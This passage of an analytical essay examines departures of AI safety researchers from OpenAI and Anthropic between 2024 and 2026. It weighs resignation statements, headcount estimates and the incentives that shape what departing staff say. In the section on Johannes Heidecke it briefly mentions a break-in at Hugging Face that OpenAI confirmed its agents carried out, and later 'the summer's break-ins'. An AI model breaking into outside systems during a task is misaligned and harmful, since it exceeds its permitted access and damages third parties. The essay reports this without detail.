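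By then OpenAI's standard exit papers no longer required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Schulman could have left the subject out, so his remark is better evidence than a polite goodbye from that spring. But it doesn't refute Leike's account of a shortage of computing power in the months before May. Leaders may well have become more committed after a public embarrassment, and Schulman, as a cofounder, may have found it easier to get what he asked for. He also said he looked forward to working at Anthropic "alongside people deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in". OpenAI had fewer such people after the Superalignment team broke up.

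He stayed at Anthropic for only about six months. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that he was joining a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. He didn't answer Fortune's email, so it is unclear whether Anthropic disappointed him or he preferred the new job.

Ilya Sutskever's farewell is harder to interpret. In May 2024, six months after voting to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial". Fortune (2025) noted in January that he had still not publicly criticised its approach to safety. He left while the old exit agreements were in force, and whether he signed one is not public. He also had a company to start, which had raised $1 billion by September, according to Fortune (2024), and a founder in that position gains little from a public fight. His vote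 against Altman doesn't settle what he thought about safety either, because the board's stated complaint was that Altman had not been "consistently candid", and Sutskever later regretted his part in the crisis.

Lilian Weng, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, announced her departure in November 2024 without a public complaint and cofounded Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on the Superalignment team, did not resign. He explains in *Openness on OpenAI* that his two-year leave was due to end anyway. The departures saddened him, and Leike's shocked him. A list of everyone who left the team that year would include Aaronson, although his reason had nothing to do with OpenAI's conduct.

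### Richard Ngo's farewell

Richard Ngo, a governance researcher who worked for Miles Brundage, resigned in November 2024, three weeks after Brundage announced his own departure. Ngo had worked on AI safety since 2018, first at Google DeepMind. The farewell message he shared publicly contains praise, doubt and very little accusation.

Ngo wrote that he found it "harder for me to trust that my work here would benefit the world", and the subtitle of Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* gives this as his reason for leaving. But Data Center Dynamics also quotes him as saying that there was "no single main driver" of his decision. He said he had really enjoyed his time at OpenAI.

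He attributed his loss of trust to unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which began with the board crisis. This is a cautious claim about leadership, since he was saying that he didn't know what had happened. Clear answers from OpenAI might have resolved his concerns.

His other doubt would have been harder for the company to resolve. He described OpenAI's mission as making AGI go well. He thought the company was making good progress towards AGI itself, but he and others had come to see that a "robustly positive" contribution to making it go well was much harder, especially for existential risks. The word "robustly" matters because a safety researcher can do useful work and still be unsure whether it helps overall, for example because a more reliable model also sells better and speeds up the race. Trustworthy leaders and unlimited funding wouldn't remove that uncertainty.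 This part of the message is therefore close to a technical claim about how hard it is to know what helps, though he did not say that alignment was failing.

Ngo also warned that the scale of AGI can amplify people's "biases, rationalizations, and tribalism", and he did not exempt critics of the labs. He asked his colleagues to act with integrity as the stakes rose. He had no new job lined up, so he had no future employer to please. The Manifold podcast, which later interviewed him, describes him as an independent researcher and the author of a collection of 22 science fiction stories, published in December 2025.

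### Counting the departures of 2024

The best-known count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by late August, so about 14 (47%) had left. The estimate covered people who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI. OpenAI had other staff who worked on the safety of its existing models.

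Kokotajlo had been gone for four months. The article does not explain whom he included, or whether he counted people OpenAI had hired since. He described the departures as people "individually giving up", but acknowledged that he could not speak to everyone's reasons.

Besides Kokotajlo, Goldman names ten people who had left: Leike, Sutskever, Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Of these ten, only Leike published a critical resignation statement that attracted much notice. Their departures alone don't show whether the other nine agreed with him.

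Later reports were less careful with the number. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) wrote that it had "become clear" that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. Fortune was presenting one former employee's estimate as established fact, and the wording now seemed to cover everyone at the company who worked on any kind of safety.

Whether 47% is a lot depends on how many people would have left anyway. The labs do not publish turnover for their safety teams, so any comparison needs an assumption. Suppose that an ordinary technology company loses 20% of its staff a year:

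| | Staff at the start | Left in eight months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AGI safety staff, by Kokotajlo's estimate | About 30 | About 14 | 47% |
| A group of the same size with 20% annual turnover | 30 | 4 | 13% |

Kokotajlo's figure is more than three times the assumed one. If he had overlooked ten people who stayed, the share who left would still be 35%. A different assumption about turnover would affect the comparison more. At a company that loses 40% of its staff a year, about eight people would have left, and the difference would be much less striking.

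OpenAI had also closed the Superalignment team partway through those eight months. People who lose both their project and their managers are likely to look for other work whatever their field, so the fairest comparison would be with departures from other teams that OpenAI has closed, but no such figures are public.

Five of OpenAI's original 11 founders were still at the company in early May 2024 and three in September, a loss of 40%. The two who left, Sutskever and Schulman, are both on Goldman's list, so using the founders as another comparison would partly count the same evidence twice.

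It is clearer that safety staff became a smaller share of OpenAI's workforce. The company had about 770 employees during the board crisis and about 1,700 a year later. Based on Kokotajlo's numbers, the share working on AGI safety fell from roughly 4% to roughly 1%. The drop would be smaller if he missed new safety hires, but the share would have fallen below 2% even if nobody had left.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for OpenAI since then, or for Anthropic at any time. News outlets have published lists instead. Transformer's list from November 2024 has 13 safety-minded people who left, two of whom OpenAI had fired. Gizmodo published a timeline in July 2026 and joked that a head of safety at OpenAI is "pretty much always leaving". The timeline's eight entries cover the departures of five people in a little over two years, along with closed teams and a change of title.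 Neither list includes the number of people who could have left, so neither can show whether the rate was rising.

### The quiet year, February 2025 to January 2026

Between Steven Adler's posts in January 2025 and Mrinank Sharma's letter in February 2026, no safety employee at a frontier lab published a resignation statement that drew comparable attention. People continued to leave or change jobs, but outsiders mostly learned of it from journalists or LinkedIn profiles.

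Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as OpenAI's head of preparedness in 2025 but stayed at the company. Obsolete reported that he had become an intern on a healthcare applications team because he wanted to build things again after years in management. A spokesperson said that he had worked closely on the next version of the preparedness framework and would probably stay involved in some capacity. OpenAI had also put safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group. His predecessor, Aleksander Madry, had moved to another job inside OpenAI in 2024, so the company had twice replaced the head of its work on catastrophic risk without either man resigning from the company.

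Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond to people in emotional distress, left OpenAI at the end of 2025. She joined Leike's team at Anthropic, according to the Taiwanese financial site cnYES. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 with a critical internal farewell message, which became public when WIRED reported on it.

One engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 wrote that safety was "more of a thing" there than people who read its critics might guess. He saw many people working on practical risks, such as hate speech and biological weapons, and fewer on theoretical ones, such as an intelligence explosion. His account is evidence against the charge that OpenAI ignored safety, but it does little to answer Leike's complaint, which was mostly about preparing for later systems.

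The lack of statements has several possible explanations. Many of the most worried people had left in 2024, so fewer remained to resign. Leike's tests at Anthropic showed models becoming better behaved during 2025, which may have reassured some staff. Or people may have been just as worried but kept it to themselves, as Cunningham did. The old exit agreements probably weren't a cause, because OpenAI had already dropped their ban on criticism. The public record can't show how much each of these mattered.

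### Johannes Heidecke and the departures of summer 2026

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff in early July 2026 that he was leaving. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Weng in 2024. The available reports quote no explanation from him.

His departure followed a reorganisation in which OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) cites WIRED's account of a memo by Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much more often and that release cycles had "come down greatly", which made it harder than ever to coordinate safety work.

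Chen argued that the merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* think a safety team inside the research division is less independent and less able to delay a product. Both effects are plausible. The reorganisation may have reduced Heidecke's authority, which would be a reason to leave, but Gizmodo acknowledges that there is no direct evidence for a darker interpretation. Chen's memo is more informative than the departure, because it supports David Robinson's later description of a rushed company and came from an executive who was defending OpenAI's plans.

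Some coverage mentions Heidecke's departure alongside the break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) points out that he left a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed what its agents had done. Before the attack, he had already told staff he was leaving, so he can't have resigned in response to it.

Three other people with safety or ethics roles left OpenAI that summer. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, announced his exit two days before Heidecke's became public. He said he had no special reason for leaving and had been considering it for some time. According to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026), he also thought he could work on AI safety from outside a frontier lab. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year.

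Four such exits in two months look less alarming given how many business executives left at about the same time. The chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, and the former chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced their departures in the same week of August. Fidji Simo, who ran the products business, had stepped down in July for health reasons, and three other senior executives had left in April. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) connects the changes to OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public, and quotes a source who called them a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership. It isn't clear whether the source meant the safety staff too. If so, some of those departures may not have been entirely voluntary, and the company would have a reason to describe the people who left as underperformers.

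### Moves between labs

Dylan Scandinaro moved in the opposite direction from Leike, Schulman and Vallone, leaving his safety role at Anthropic in February 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. OpenAI had advertised the job in December 2025 with a salary of $550,000 (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*), and Altman had warned that it would be stressful. Scandinaro wrote in a post that there was "a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*).

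His move shows why a transfer is poor evidence that someone has lost faith in the lab they left. He evidently thought the danger was serious and the time short, and decided he should work at the company others had quit over similar fears. Someone may also take a job like this because a badly prepared lab needs the help more. The known moves favour Anthropic, but four people are too few to show which lab safety staff prefer.

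### The people who stayed

OpenAI can close a team without most of its members leaving the company. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company transferred all seven employees when it broke up the group in early 2026. The Next Web calls this team the successor to Superalignment, but its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission, so its closure is little evidence of how much alignment research continued. Kokotajlo told Goldman that after the Superalignment team ended, some of its remaining members moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. He still had friends at OpenAI who worked on AGI safety.

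A researcher's decision to stay or leave is not a reliable sign of contentment or protest. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks stayed at Anthropic and published bleaker views of alignment than most of the people who resigned did. A worried researcher may stay because the work is useful, because a replacement would be less careful, or because the lab has the only models worth studying.

Staying can also change what people believe. Kokotajlo warned that majority opinion and the company's incentives shape what staff consider reasonable, so they tend to conclude that their own lab should win the race. Leaving can influence beliefs too, because former employees often join organisations whose members already think AI development is reckless. Asking only those who stayed would probably make the labs look better than they are, and asking only those who resigned in protest would probably make them look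 worse.

### Why some people speak and others keep quiet

Alex Turner told NDTV that researchers who quit are "saying there's smoke because there's smoke". That may be true, but people who saw no cause for alarm have little reason to give interviews about it. Other pressures discourage those who did from speaking, so the public record could overstate or understate how widespread concern was.

Financial incentives mostly discourage former employees from criticizing their companies. OpenAI's old exit agreements put earned shares at risk, and even without a contract, former employees who own shares lose money if their criticism lowers the company's value. This incentive is strongest just before a company goes public. The record therefore contains too few complaints, and those it contains come disproportionately from people who feel strongly enough to accept the loss or who, like Jacob Coxon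 at Anthropic, have no shares in the company to lose.

Confidentiality affects what people say more than whether they speak. A former employee can write that AI may kill everyone without revealing a secret, but may not be able to describe a skipped test or a refused request for computing power. Sharma could name his two internal documents but could not publish them. As a result, the statements contain too many general warnings and too few checkable facts about particular companies. A reader could easily conclude that safety staff worry mainly about the technology, when some are forbidden to describe what worried them at work.

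A person's next job can make their resignation statement more or less critical. Sutskever and Weng later started companies that need investors, and researchers who hope to work at another lab have a reason not to seem troublesome. As a result, fewer complaints come from people who are still building AI. Those who join campaign groups or found nonprofits have less need to be polite, and their new work depends partly on other people sharing their concern. People who join a competitor may criticise their old employer more readily than their new one, which is a reason for caution when former OpenAI staff praise Anthropic.

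Journalists make the departures look more alarming than they were. Schulman's praise for OpenAI's leaders received far less attention than Leike's phrase about "shiny products", and a researcher who leaves because a contract has ended rarely makes the news. Reporters also include quiet departures in stories about protest, as they did with Heidecke's. This exaggerates how many people left over safety, though the same attention sometimes uncovers complaints, such as Cunningham's, that would have stayed private.

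Loyalty makes departing staff complain less often and more mildly. Most have friends at the company, and many want those friends to succeed at making it safer. Brundage wrote warmly about OpenAI in 2024 but later became much more critical. Achiam cited no complaint as a reason for leaving in July 2026, but by October he was largely agreeing in public with Robinson's criticism of OpenAI. He may have changed his mind after the summer's break-ins, or he may have already agreed when he left.
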